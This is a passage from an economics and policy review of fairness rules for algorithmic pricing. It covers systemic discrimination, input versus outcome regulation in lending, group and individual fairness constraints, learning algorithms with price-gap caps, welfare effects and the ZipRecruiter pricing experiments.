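After averaging out group membership, group 1 still pays 30 more than group 0, because more of its members live where x = 1. Lindholm and colleagues take the list of permitted variables as given and say that their adjustment does not seek to correct historical or current injustices. Whether the 30 is acceptable depends partly on why group 1 lives there. If covenants once kept its members out of other districts, as they kept Black families out of large parts of many American cities, the 30 is a later cost of that exclusion. The insurer that charges it need not have excluded anyone, just as Edgeworth's employers need not have caused the crowding of women into a few occupations when they paid them their marginal product.

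Crowding affects other markets through workers' incomes. In the earlier example of three trades, women earned 40 and equally able men earned 70 because the unions had closed two trades to women. A lender that set interest rates by income would charge the women more, even if it had no record of their sex and made no error about their ability to repay.

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) provides terms for this. Direct discrimination is treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker sees is the same. Systemic discrimination is a difference in the treatment of equally qualified people that arises because discrimination elsewhere has changed their other characteristics. The two add up to total discrimination. The paper's leading example is the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which concerned a diploma rule like the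 one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. Black employees had faced discrimination in schooling, and the diploma had no bearing on whether they could do the jobs.

To measure the systemic part, they asked hiring managers to rate three sets of CVs for entry-level jobs. The first set had white-sounding names and the work experience that white applicants would have gained, based on an earlier study of how often employers took them forward. The second had Black-sounding names and the same experience. The third had Black-sounding names and the more limited experience that Black applicants would have gained. Managers rated the first and second sets about equally, so a conventional test with matched CVs would have found almost no discrimination. They rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first, even though the researchers had told them why the experience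 differed. The published version, *Systemic Discrimination* (2025), reports field experiments in which bias against inexperienced Black applicants also built up over successive rounds of hiring.

These experiments concern jobs, but the framework also applies to prices. The researcher must define who counts as equally qualified. If that means two people in the same neighbourhood, the averaged-out prices contain no discrimination. If it means two people who would have lived in the same neighbourhood without the covenants, some or all of the 30 is systemic discrimination. Researchers cannot use statistics to choose between these definitions, and the second also requires an estimate of where people would have lived.

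### Should the law regulate inputs at all?

*Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020) sets out the legal scholar Talia Gillis's objections to four kinds of rule about what goes into a pricing model. These rules exclude protected characteristics, exclude their proxies, limit the model to an approved list of variables, or neutralise the protected characteristic statistically. She argues that all four examine inputs, as traditional fair-lending law does, and that this approach no longer works when a model can find correlations anywhere in a large dataset.

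Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, supports this with a simulated lender. She took real mortgage applications from Boston, assigned simulated defaults to them and trained a machine-learning model to predict who would default. When race was left out, the model still took it into account through other variables, and leaving inputs out can widen the differences between groups. The simulation shows that these effects can occur, but it is weak evidence of their size because Gillis had no record of actual defaults. She derived them partly from lenders' past decisions to accept or reject applicants, which may themselves have been biased.

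She objects that approved lists may preserve old disadvantages. A list confined to traditional credit data works against people who have never had a loan, whereas a record of their income and spending might show that they would repay. She distinguishes inputs that accurately record the effects of inequality, such as a woman's lower pay, from inputs that measure people badly, such as a credit file that omits some of their borrowing. More data can correct the second kind but not the first, because the lower pay is real.

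Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes instead. They would run a lender's model on a set of borrowers, compare the prices that similar borrowers receive, and check whether a new model produces wider or narrower gaps than the old one.

The case for input rules rests partly on existing law. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* argues that predictive accuracy alone has never been a sufficient defence in American discrimination cases, and proposes a statistical test for firms to apply to each input when designing or reviewing a model. A firm can run the test before it harms anyone, and a rejected applicant can understand the result. Outcome rules can also reintroduce direct discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues (2024) point out that methods which equalise average prices by transforming the data must adjust each customer's inputs according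 to their group, by amounts that vary between insurers.

In the neighbourhood example, the averaged-out price avoids that problem but leaves a gap of 30, which an outcome test would detect. A regulator would have to decide whether the neighbourhood's own effect of 50 justifies the gap. The regulator would also need to know each customer's group to run the test.

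## Which fairness constraints are applied to automated pricing, and can they hold together?

A regulator who tests prices rather than inputs must first decide which quantity should be equal between groups. Researchers have written several answers as constraints on a seller, who maximises profit but may choose only prices that keep the gap in that quantity small. Some of these constraints resemble existing rules, such as New York's ban on charging more for similar goods according to the buyer's sex, while others exist only in models.

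### Four gaps between two groups

Suppose each group faces a single price, as in the base example. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, compare the groups by four measures. In the table, V is a customer's value for the good and p is the price their group pays.

| Measure | Formula | Group A at 60 | Group B at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | p | 60 | 50 |
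| Share who buy | P(V ≥ p) | 40% | 37.5% |
| Average surplus | E[max(V − p, 0)] | 8 | 5.63 |
| Average value among non-buyers | E[V given V < p] | 30 | 25 |

A college that wants students from every background might look at the share of each group that buys. Average surplus counts non-buyers as zero, so it measures the whole group's gain from the sale. The last measure covers only the people who are priced out. Here the non-buyers in group A wanted the good more than those in group B.

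The regulator or the seller then picks a factor α between 0 and 1. The gap on the chosen measure may be at most 1 − α times the gap the seller would choose without the constraint, so an α of 0 changes nothing and an α of 1 requires the gap to be zero. In the base example, an α of 0.5 allows a price gap of up to 5, or a gap in purchase shares of up to 1.25 percentage points.

Elmachtoub and colleagues also consider rules that protect whoever is worst off instead of shrinking a gap. They call these rules Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. A price cap of 55 would lower group A's price and leave group B's at 50. Limits on what patients pay for insulin work this way.

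The four measures can require price changes in opposite directions. The next table keeps group A's price at 60 and shows what group B would have to pay to equalise each measure.

| Equal between the groups | Price to B | Share of B that buys | Surplus per member of B | Value among B's non-buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 25% | 2.50 | 30 |
| Share who buy | 48 | 40% | 6.40 | 24 |
| Average surplus | 44.2 | 44.7% | 8 | 22.1 |
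| Value among non-buyers | 60 | 25% | 2.50 | 30 |

If both groups had to be charged the same price, group B would pay 10 more than the seller would like to charge it. If the same share of each group had to buy, group B would pay 2 less than the seller would like, and the price gap between the groups would widen from 10 to 12.

### Why all four cannot be equal

Cohen and colleagues prove that if average values differ between the groups, no prices can make all four measures equal. The proof splits a group's average value into the part that belongs to non-buyers and the part that belongs to buyers, each of whom values the good at the price plus their own surplus:

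E[V] = E[V given V < p] × P(V < p) + E[max(V − p, 0)] + p × P(V ≥ p).

A group's average value equals the non-buyers' average value times the share who don't buy, plus the average surplus across the group, plus the price times the share who buy. If the price, the share who buy, the average surplus and the non-buyers' average value were the same in both groups, the average values would be too. In the base example, the sum is 30 × 0.6 + 8 + 60 × 0.4 = 50 for group A and 25 × 0.625 + 5.63 + 50 × 0.375 = 40 for group B.

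Equal averages are necessary but not enough. Suppose two groups both value a good at 1 on average. Values in the first are spread evenly from 0 to 2, while values in the second follow an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones. At a price of 1.594, about 20 per cent of each group buys. But average surplus is 0.04 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, because the second has a few customers who value the good very highly.

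Few regulators would want all four equalities at once, so the results on pairs matter more. With linear demand, equal prices and equal average values among non-buyers can hold together, because non-buyers' values average half the price in any group where somebody buys. No other pair can hold together when one group has higher values. If the same share of each group buys, the group with higher values pays a higher price, gets more surplus and has higher values among its non-buyers. If both groups pay the same price, the group with higher values gets more surplus.

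With exponential demand, no two of the fairness constraints can hold together at a positive price if the groups' average values for the product differ. For example, a group's average surplus equals its average value times the share of the group who buy, so two groups with equal shares and different average values must have different average surpluses.

These results concern exact equality. Partial versions of the constraints can sometimes be met together, but at a cost. In the base example, the highest prices that halve both the price gap and the gap in purchase shares are 30 for group A and 25 for group B, half what the seller would choose without the constraints.

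### When every customer gets a different price

Personalised pricing gives each group a range of prices, so a fairness rule must say how to compare two groups' ranges. Kallus defines several ways to do this, most of them based on prices and purchases, which an auditor can observe. Surplus is harder to audit because nobody sees the most a buyer would have paid.

Price parity requires both groups to face the same distribution of prices. A weaker form requires only the same average price. If everyone in one group pays 50, while half of the other pay 30 and half pay 70, the averages match but the distributions don't. Conditional parity requires the same price for any two people with the same data, whatever their group. The monopolist in the previous section who priced by neighbourhood meets this rule but charges group A more on average.

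Kallus also considers prices among buyers only, since people who decline an offer pay nothing. Equalising the prices buyers pay can conflict with equalising the prices offered. Suppose the seller offers 40 to half of each group and 70 to the other half. Both groups get the same offers, but buyers in group A pay 50 on average and buyers in group B pay 46, because few people in group B accept 70. A seller could try to equalise both average offers and average accepted prices by randomising prices differently for each group. *Doubly Fair Dynamic Pricing* (2022) shows that an algorithm that always keeps average offers equal, and loses as little revenue as possible, must let average accepted prices differ for a time while it learns demand.

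Another of Kallus's measures tracks errors in ranking people by how much they value the good. When one person is drawn at random from each group and the person from group A faces the higher price, it measures how often that person values the good more. In the base example this happens 60 per cent of the time, so in two out of five such pairs the higher price goes to the person who values the good less. A rule could require such errors to fall equally on both groups.

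#### Similar people, similar prices

Individual fairness compares customers with each other, without reference to groups. *Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets* (Das, Dhamal and colleagues, 2022) requires the difference between two customers' prices to be at most a constant times the distance between them, meaning how much their recorded features differ. If the distance counts only income and past purchases, a man and a woman who match on both must pay the same, but if it also counts postcode, the rule allows wide price gaps between groups in a segregated city.

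Das and colleagues prove that the best fair prices earn more than half of what unrestricted prices would, provided each segment's revenue, plotted against price, rises to a peak and then falls along a curve that always bends downwards. Without that condition, they say, the loss has no limit, but it can only grow without limit if there are many segments. With two segments, the seller can keep at least half the revenue by charging everyone the best price for whichever segment earns more. If a hundred customers value a good at 100, 50, 33.3 and so on down to 1, personal prices would bring in about 519, while a single price would bring in at most 100.

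#### Equal prices at equal cost

Strack and Yang allow prices to reflect cost. For every level of cost c and every set of prices M, their rule requires

P(price in M, given cost c and group A) = P(price in M, given cost c and group B).

The rule still allows personalised prices. Suppose each group has two customers, and each customer costs 20 to serve. Group A's customers value the good at 50 and 90, and group B's at 40 and 80. A seller who knows these values can charge 40 to the lower-value customer in each group and 80 to the higher-value one. Both groups then face the same two prices equally often, and the seller makes 160, compared with 180 without the rule and 120 with a single price. Strack and Yang prove that the seller's problem always reduces to pairing customers across groups in this way and choosing one price for each pair.

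The stricter version of the rule requires both groups to have the same chance of buying and the same distribution of prices actually paid. In the base example, a uniform price of 54 meets the original rule but not the stricter one, because 46 per cent of group A would buy while only 32.5 per cent of group B would.

Auditors usually test a simpler form, asking whether one group pays more on average at the same measured risk. Huang and Hooker call this conditional demographic parity, and all 34 Illinois car insurers failed the test. They warn that the usual formula for the margin of error treats the variation a regression cannot explain as chance. But pricing software normally gives the same quote for the same inputs, so that variation comes from the regression not matching the pricing formula.

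### Constraints in a system that is still learning

These definitions all assume that the seller knows demand. Real software has to estimate it, so a fairness constraint can be applied either when the model estimates demand or when the optimiser picks the price. Elmachtoub and colleagues compare the two approaches. Constraining the estimates leaves the pricing team free to pursue profit, while constraining the price keeps the demand estimates unbiased. Under the Rawlsian rules, both methods produce the same prices.

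They also examine a common rule in machine learning, which requires the model's errors to be equally large for both groups. If the software already fits each group as well as it can, it loses the least accuracy by equalising the errors through a worse fit for the better-fitted group. If that is group A, the software could overstate how sharply the group reacts to price by a tenth and charge 55.5 instead of 60, or understate it by a tenth and charge 65.6. Both prices satisfy the rule equally well, so the rule alone is a poor guide to fair prices.

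A system that sells while it learns must also try out prices to see how customers respond. Liu and Sun (2025), in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, design an algorithm for a seller who may charge different groups different prices, but only up to a fixed difference for customers with the same features. The algorithm works as follows, where T is the number of customers who will arrive.

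1. For an opening period whose length grows with √T, the seller draws each price at random without regard to group.
2. It fits a straight-line demand curve for each group, using customers' features as well as prices.
3. For every later customer, it calculates the best price for each group. If these differ by less than the cap, with a small allowance for estimation error, it charges them. Otherwise it chooses the most profitable pair of prices that differ by exactly the cap.

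With a cap of 5 in the base example, the last step would give prices of about 57 and 52.

Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, the revenue lost compared with a seller who knows demand from the start and obeys the same cap. Regret excludes the cost of the cap itself, about half a per cent of profit in the base example. The opening period loses revenue in proportion to its length, N. Afterwards the loss per customer is roughly 1/N, because revenue is nearly flat around the best price and small pricing errors lose little. Over T customers, the total is roughly N + T/N, which is smallest when N is about √T, so regret grows with √T. A seller with a hundred times as many customers therefore loses a tenth as much on each. Liu and Sun prove that no algorithm under such a cap can make regret grow more slowly.

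Customers can also lie about their group. Black homeowners have asked white friends to stand in for them when an appraiser visited, and some got much higher valuations. Liu and Sun therefore cap the price gap between groups below what it would cost a customer to pass as a member of the other group, so that customers don't gain by lying. This works only once customers have learned from published prices that the gap is small.

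The algorithm was tested on 480,776 American mortgages from 2022. Non-white borrowers paid about 1.3 basis points more than comparable white ones. In simulations based on these loans, the algorithm's regret was 30.71 per cent lower than that of a fair policy that did not account for borrowers misreporting their race. This figure is weak evidence about real lending, because the comparison assumes that every disadvantaged borrower misreports.

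#### Why the form of the cap matters

Cohen, Miao and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Pricing with Fairness Constraints*, also achieve nearly the lowest possible regret, with a further limit on how much each group's price may change over time. Regret is much larger if the cap is a fraction of the gap the seller would otherwise choose, as with the factor α. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (published in *Operations Research* in 2025), find that regret then grows as T^(4/5). For a million selling periods, √T is 1,000 and T^(4/5) is about 63,000, though the actual losses also depend on constants.

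The difference arises because the seller has to find the two unconstrained prices before it knows the cap. Revenue hardly changes near its peak, so finding the peak to within e takes about 1/e⁴ experiments. After N experiments, the seller's estimate of the cap is therefore still off by roughly N^(−1/4). This error loses more revenue than an ordinary pricing error of the same size, because capped prices lie on the slopes of the revenue curves rather than at their peaks. The experiments lose about N in revenue and the later errors lose about T × N^(−1/4), and these losses balance when N is T^(4/5).

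Chen, Lyu and colleagues still prefer the relative cap because a regulator can apply one fraction to every product, whereas a gap of 5 is large for a sandwich and trivial for a car. This is reasonable for a regulator supervising many products, but a shop that sells few units of each would spend much of its time experimenting.

A rule about purchase shares is harder still to follow, because the seller cannot know the shares before it has sold anything. Chen, Lyu and colleagues replace the strict rule with a penalty for breaking it. *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (2023), which limits how steeply prices may rise with a customer's estimated taste for the product, uses a safety margin instead. Its algorithm experiments for about T^(2/3) of T periods, or 10,000 out of a million, and then applies a slightly tighter limit than the rule requires, in case its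 estimates are wrong.

#### Friends who compare prices

An algorithm can pursue an individual and a group constraint together. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to set prices for people who compare what they pay with their friends. Customers who pay more than their friends' average buy less, and those who pay less buy more. The gap between men's and women's average prices may be at most 0.5. During training, a second network learns to predict each customer's sex from the information used to set the price, and the pricing network learns to make those predictions less accurate.

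One test of a pricing system used friendship data from Pokec, a Slovak social network, and simulated demand. In one version of the system, average profit per customer was 10.85, compared with 5.90 under a single price, and the gap between men and women was 0.16. Customers paid on average 45.64 less than their friends.

That last figure is possible because the price paid by someone with many friends enters many comparisons. Suppose one person has ten friends who don't know each other, and pays 100 while each of them pays 20. Ten people feel favoured by 80 and one feels overcharged by 80, so the average person pays about 65 less than their friends. Average differences this large can arise only if high prices fall on people with many friends, so the system satisfies its measure of individual fairness partly by overcharging them.

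### Which theory each constraint answers

The constraints apply differently to price gaps caused by dislike, inference and exclusion, although none of them is defined in terms of these causes. Each case in the table below isolates one cause. Values run from 0 to 100 in both groups and costs are 20 unless the table shows otherwise. The crowded group can buy from only three sellers, who serve nobody else.

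| Cause of the gap | Prices | Equal price | Equal price at equal cost | Equal share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker: a coefficient of 10 | 65 and 60 | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Phelps: values up to 100 and 80 | 60 and 50 | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Costs of 40 and 20 | 70 and 60 | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| Edgeworth: three sellers and nine | 40 and 28 | Kept by each seller | Kept by each seller | Kept by each seller |

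Requiring equal prices at equal cost forbids both the prejudiced pricing of Becker's seller and pricing based on an accurate guess about willingness to pay. A regulator can enforce the rule without knowing which of the two caused a price gap. The rule still allows prices to differ when true costs differ.

How far the rule limits guesses about cost depends on what counts as a customer's cost. The insurer in the section on Phelps breaks the rule if cost means what each customer will actually cost, but complies if it means the insurer's best estimate, including what the insurer infers from the customer's group. A regulator who leaves the definition to the insurer therefore permits most of the guessing that Phelps described.

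Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei assume that the seller is not prejudiced and charges groups different prices only because they value the good differently, so their constraints are limits on inference. They suggest several reasons why a group might value a good more, including tastes, higher search costs and not knowing rivals' prices, and cite a finding that East Asian Americans are 1.5 times as likely to buy test preparation. That finding would help to explain The Princeton Review's prices, but some of the other reasons look more like Edgeworth's account.

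The assumption matters when a regulator applies the factor α to real sellers. Suppose two groups have identical values and costs, and a seller with a discrimination coefficient of 20 charges them 70 and 60. If the regulator starts from the seller's current prices, an α of 0.5 still allows a gap of 5. A seller without prejudice would have no gap and would be allowed none. A relative cap based on current prices therefore allows the most prejudiced sellers the largest gaps. The regulator could avoid this by calculating the most profitable prices itself, but it would need the seller's demand data.

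A rule requiring equal purchase shares can also permit prejudiced pricing. In the base example, the unprejudiced seller breaks this rule, while a seller with a coefficient of 5 against group A would comply. That seller would charge group A 62.5, at which 37.5 per cent of the group buys, the same share as in group B.

Even so, equal purchase shares come closest to Edgeworth's concern with access, because they count how many people in each group get the good. In the crowding case, 60 per cent of the excluded group buys, compared with 72 per cent of the other group. But the three sellers that serve the excluded group have no other customers, so a rule that equalises shares within each seller cannot close the gap. A regulator could instead compare shares across the market and order the three sellers to charge 28, which would raise the excluded group's share to 72 per cent. Its members would still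 have three shops to choose from while everyone else had nine, so the order would not give buyers the equal freedom of choice that Edgeworth's definition of equal pay required for workers.

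## Who gains and who loses when prices must be made fair?

In the base example, a rule that equalises prices takes a little from the seller and moves much more between the two groups. If the groups are the same size and the seller may charge only one price, its best price is 54.44.

| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Price to group A | 60 | 54.44 |
| Price to group B | 50 | 54.44 |
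| Surplus per member of A | 8 | 10.38 |
| Surplus per member of B | 5.63 | 4.08 |
| Profit from one member of each group | 27.25 | 26.69 |
| Total welfare | 40.88 | 41.15 |

Group A's surplus rises by 30 per cent and group B's falls by 27 per cent, while total welfare rises by less than 1 per cent. The seller sells exactly as much as before, but out of a hundred people in each group, about 5.6 more members of A buy the good and about 5.6 fewer members of B do. The members of B who stop buying value the good at between 50 and 54.44, and the members of A who start buying value it at between 54.44 and 60, so these units go to people who would pay 5 more on average.

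That counts as a gain in social welfare, but a doubtful one if group B's members are willing to pay less because they are poorer. They may want the good just as much but have less to spend on it.

If group B's values run only to 40, a seller that can set separate prices charges group A 60 and group B 30, and a quarter of group B buys. Under one price, the most profitable way to keep some of group B buying is to charge about 38.57, which earns 12.07 from one member of each group. The seller earns 16 by charging 60 and selling only to group A, so it chooses that price. Group A gains nothing from the rule, group B loses its surplus of 1.25 per member, and the seller loses 2.50 per pair of members, one from each group. With these costs and equal groups, the seller stops selling to group B whenever B's highest value is below about 49.

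### Output and welfare

Pigou proved in 1920 that with straight-line demand, separate prices and a single price lead to the same total sales, provided the seller serves every group either way. *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature* (Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers, 2009) splits the effect of separate prices on welfare into two parts. Separate prices misallocate the good, because some people who buy at the low price value it less than others who refuse the high one. They may also change total sales, and each extra sale adds to welfare because the price is above the cost. In the base example total sales stay the same, so only the misallocation remains. When group B's values stop at 40, and each group has a hundred people, separate prices raise total sales from 40 to 65, and the gain from the extra sales is larger than the loss from misallocation.

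Varian proved in 1985 that separate prices can raise welfare only if they raise total sales. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson had argued in 1933 that whether sales rise depends on how the two demand curves bend, and the American economist Richard Schmalensee extended her analysis in 1981. Sales rise if the price goes up where few buyers leave and comes down where many new buyers arrive. According to *Joan Robinson Was Almost Right*, her conjecture holds once economists measure the bend correctly.

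For example, suppose group B's values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30. The seller would still charge group B 50 and group A 60. If it had to charge both groups the same price, it would charge about 58. Sales would fall from 58.9 to 56.4 per hundred people in each group. Welfare would also fall, from 35.3 to 34.6, even though the seller would still serve both groups.

Aguirre and colleagues give a condition that a regulator could check from the prices a seller already charges. It uses the pass-through rate, the share of a small cost increase that the seller adds to its price. Separate prices are better for welfare than one price if the seller's margin multiplied by the pass-through rate is at least as large for the group that pays less as for the other group. Under the halfway rule, the seller passes on half of any cost increase, so in the base example the results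 are 15 for group B and 20 for group A, and the condition fails. If group B's demand is exponential, the seller passes on the whole increase to that group, so its result is 30 and the condition holds.

The regulator could estimate pass-through from how prices responded to past cost changes, without estimating demand. But the condition assumes that the seller would still serve both groups at one price, which the regulator would have to check separately.

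Cowan's *The welfare effects of third-degree price discrimination* shows that when groups' demand curves differ only in scale and position, separate prices lower welfare for most of the demand curves economists commonly use. Groups A and B in the base example differ in this way.

### A little fairness and a lot

The other fairness constraints move money in different directions. The next table shows what the seller in the base example would do if it had to fully equalise each measure.

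| Equal between the groups | Price to A | Price to B | Surplus per member of A | Surplus per member of B | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50 | 8 | 5.63 | 27.25 | 40.88 |
| Price | 54.44 | 54.44 | 10.38 | 4.08 | 26.69 | 41.15 |
| Share who buy | 61.11 | 48.89 | 7.56 | 6.05 | 27.22 | 40.83 |
| Average surplus | 63.23 | 47.11 | 6.76 | 6.76 | 27.04 | 40.56 |

Equalising the average value among non-buyers gives the same prices as equalising price. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with straight-line demand, equalising purchase shares or surplus always lowers welfare, while a small step towards equal prices always raises it. But in the table, group B does best under the two rules that lower welfare and worst under the rule that raises it. A regulator who wants to help the group with less to spend would therefore choose a different rule from one who wants the largest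 total welfare.

The first reductions in the price gap cost the seller the least profit. If the regulator limits the gap to 5 instead of 10, the seller charges about 57.2 and 52.2. This achieves three-quarters of the welfare gain from a single price and costs the seller only a quarter of the profit that a single price would.

Narrowing the price gap too far can undo the gain. When no buyer in group B values the product at more than 40, the seller would like a gap of 30, and the result depends on how much of that gap the regulator allows.

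| Largest gap allowed | Price to A | Price to B | Surplus per member of A | Surplus per member of B | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 8 | 1.25 | 18.50 | 27.75 |
| 12 | 47.14 | 35.14 | 13.97 | 0.29 | 16.19 | 30.45 |
| 11 or less | 60 | Too high for anyone | 8 | 0 | 16 | 24 |

With a limit of 12, the seller still earns slightly more than the 16 it could make from group A alone. With a limit of 11, serving both groups would earn it slightly less than 16, so it gives up group B and welfare drops by a fifth. In Cohen and colleagues' example, 65 per cent of customers have values up to 4.5, the others have values up to 1, and each sale costs 0.6. Welfare peaks at a fairness level of about 0.2, which means closing a fifth of the gap, and falls below its starting point as soon as the regulator requires more. The worst rule is therefore only slightly stricter than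 the best one, so a regulator unsure of the demand curves should stop well short of the peak.

Under straight-line demand, a rule that equalizes the average value among each group's non-buyers avoids this problem. If nobody in group B buys, the average among its non-buyers is 20, and raising group B's price cannot increase it, so the seller can equalize the averages only by lowering group A's price. The seller would charge both groups 38.57, and welfare would rise to 30.96. But the seller's profit would fall by more than a third, which might close a shop with high fixed costs, and group B would gain almost nothing.

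Cohen and colleagues ran simulations with other demand curves and found that small steps towards equal prices still helped, while large steps could still price a group out of the market. The rule about non-buyers no longer raised welfare in every case. With more than two groups, total welfare does not always fall when the seller stops serving one of them.

A seller barred from using group membership to set prices may be unable to meet a fairness target. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the seller can vary its prices only by a permitted trait such as loyalty status. Each price change moves the share of people who buy by the same amount in both protected groups, so no set of prices narrows the gap between them unless the seller loses some of its customers altogether.

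### When the seller knows what each customer would pay

So far, each group has faced one price. Under Strack and Yang's rule of equal prices at equal cost, a monopolist that knows every customer's value pairs customers across the groups, as in the earlier example with four customers. When the groups are the same size, it can charge each pair the lower of the two values and sell to both, or charge the higher value and sell to one. Charging the higher value is more profitable if the margin at that price is more than twice the margin at the lower value. The seller chooses the pairs that maximize its total profit.

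Suppose each group has three customers and each sale costs 20. Group A's customers value the good at 100, 70 and 40, and group B's at 70, 50 and 30. The most profitable matching is this one.

| Value in A | Value in B | Price to both | Who buys | Profit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 100 | A's customer | 80 | None |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | Both | 100 | None |
| 40 | 50 | 40 | Both | 40 | 10 for B's customer |

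The odd-looking first pair makes sense because group B's lowest-value customer is worth only 10 to the seller. Quoting that customer a price too high for them lets the seller charge 100 to the customer who will pay it.

Without the rule, the seller would charge each customer their full value and earn 240. All six would buy, and none would keep any surplus. The rule costs the seller 20. One member of group B gains 10, and another, who would have bought at 30, no longer buys. Group A gains nothing.

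Strack and Yang prove that a similar pattern holds for large groups with smoothly spread values. Customers with high values pay all they are willing to pay, those with low values cannot buy, and some in the middle keep a surplus. The pattern stays much the same if the seller can only roughly estimate each customer's value.

Which group gains more depends partly on their sizes. Suppose group B has ten times as many customers, with ten people at each value. The seller would then fit its prices to group B and charge 70, 50 and 30. Group B's members would pay their full value, while group A's three customers would have a combined surplus of 60. A group's surplus falls as its share of the market grows, so this kind of rule tends to favour minorities, whether or not they are disadvantaged.

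The rule does little to limit the seller's profit. Strack and Yang prove that the seller always keeps more than half of the total gains from trade. In a case with no costs, exponentially distributed values and equal groups, the seller keeps at least 95 per cent, compared with less than 40 per cent under a single price. In the six-customer example, the seller keeps 220 of a possible 240. A regulator concerned about the level of prices as well as gaps between groups would need another rule.

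Under the stricter version of the rule, which covers purchases as well as the prices offered, the seller has to sell to both members of a pair or to neither. It does best by matching customers in order of value and charging each pair the lower of its two values, which gives prices of 70, 50 and 30. Everybody buys and the seller earns 180. Group A's surplus is 60, and group B's falls from 10 to 0.

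Strack and Yang conclude that the stricter rule hurts the group with lower values and, if that group is poorer, benefits richer people. This is correct when measured by surplus, but the rule also lets the customer who values the good at 30 buy it. For health insurance or a first loan, a regulator might reasonably care more about that access than about the lost surplus of 10.

A rule that equalised average surplus between the two groups would achieve even less, because a seller could comply by charging every customer the most they would pay, leaving both groups with no surplus.

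### Competition and buyers' reactions

All these results apply to a monopolist, and competition can reverse them. Strack and Yang cite a 1988 finding by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives that consumers can be better off when two rival sellers personalise their prices than when each charges everyone the same price.

Suppose two shops stand at opposite ends of a street and customers are spread evenly between them. Each sale costs a shop 20, and walking the whole street costs a customer 10. If each shop must charge all its customers the same price, both charge 30. A shop that wants customers from the far end would have to cut its price for its neighbours too, so it competes only weakly for them.

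If the shops can price by address, each offers the good at 20 to customers who live nearer the other shop. The nearer shop can charge those customers only 20 plus the cost of the extra walk, so prices run from 20 in the middle of the street to 30 at the ends. Suppose group A lives in the outer quarters of the street and group B in the middle half. Group A pays 27.50 on average and group B pays 22.50. A rule requiring one price would close this gap of 5 by making both groups pay 30.

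*Fairness Regulation of Prices in Competitive Markets* studies a related rule, a limit on how much more a firm may charge loyal customers than new ones. British regulators have proposed or adopted such rules against what they call the loyalty penalty. In the paper's model, two firms compete in two markets, and each firm has the loyal customers in one of them. When competition is fierce, the limit softens it and leaves nobody worse off. When competition is already weak, the limit can raise prices to the level that colluding firms would choose. A version of the model adds a ceiling on the price itself, which would directly limit this increase.

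The benefit of competition also depends on sellers making different guesses about the same customer. Suppose two sellers each quote 50 or 60 with equal probability. If their estimates are independent, the lower quote averages 52.50. If both use the same software and always reach the same estimate, it averages 55. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves that, in its model of two competing firms, consumers do worse as the firms' predictions become more alike. A rule that compares groups would not detect this, because both groups could be paying the higher prices.

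*Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* likewise argues that the same data can help a monopolist extract more from buyers and help competing firms undercut each other. The effect of a fairness rule therefore depends on how many sellers each buyer can really choose from. Mortgage borrowers who ask only one lender for a quote are closer to the monopoly case, even if there are many lenders.

*Price Regulation and Network Spillovers* (2025) models customers whose purchases encourage others to buy. When this encouragement is strong enough, a ban on price discrimination can harm the seller and benefit consumers, but the result reverses if customers with high and low values swap places.

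Buyers' resentment can narrow a price gap without any rule. If group A in the base example resented each unit of the gap as much as a price increase of 0.1, the seller would charge about 57.8 and 51.5, and the gap would shrink from 10 to 6.3. Su and Li (2026), in *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms*, add that a platform has more to lose from resentful buyers if it also earns a lot from the sellers it connects them with. They use this to explain why the food-delivery company Takeaway.com says it does not tailor prices while Uber has continued to do so. This comparison is weak evidence because the two companies differ in many other ways.

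### Evidence on who gains from personalised prices

The best direct evidence comes from the recruitment website ZipRecruiter, whose customers were businesses advertising jobs. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, first randomised the monthly price shown to new customers in September 2015. From the responses of about 7,900 firms, they estimated how demand varied with the information each firm gave about itself at registration. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99. They calculated that the most profitable single price was $327, and that personalised prices would range from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277.

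They predicted that, compared with the single price of $327, personalised prices would raise profit by 19 per cent and lower total consumer surplus by 25 per cent. Customers as a group would lose about three times as much as the seller gained, although 63 per cent of them would pay less. Most of the gains would go to smaller companies and those with part-time staff, and most of the losses would fall on larger companies that offered more employee benefits. With the $499 ceiling that the management wanted, consumer surplus would fall by 2 per cent and profit would rise by 8 per cent.

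Dubé and Misra also used welfare measures that give more weight to customers with little surplus. Personalised prices did better than the single price of $327 only when the measure gave those customers much more weight. The advantage was about 1 per cent on the geometric mean of customers' surplus and 39 per cent on the harmonic mean, which gives them even more weight. A regulator faces a similar choice about how to weight customers in the base example, where separate prices lower total consumer surplus but help group B.

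They tested the prices on new customers that November.

| Price shown | Share who bought | Revenue per potential customer |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalised, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

These results were close to the predictions, though the difference between the last two rows was only marginally significant. The trial measured sales and revenue, while the figures for consumer surplus come from the estimated demand curves. The 63 per cent who gained were better off than they would have been at $327, a price that ZipRecruiter had never charged. Every personalised price calculated from the first experiment was above the old price of $99, so all of those customers would have been worse off than before.

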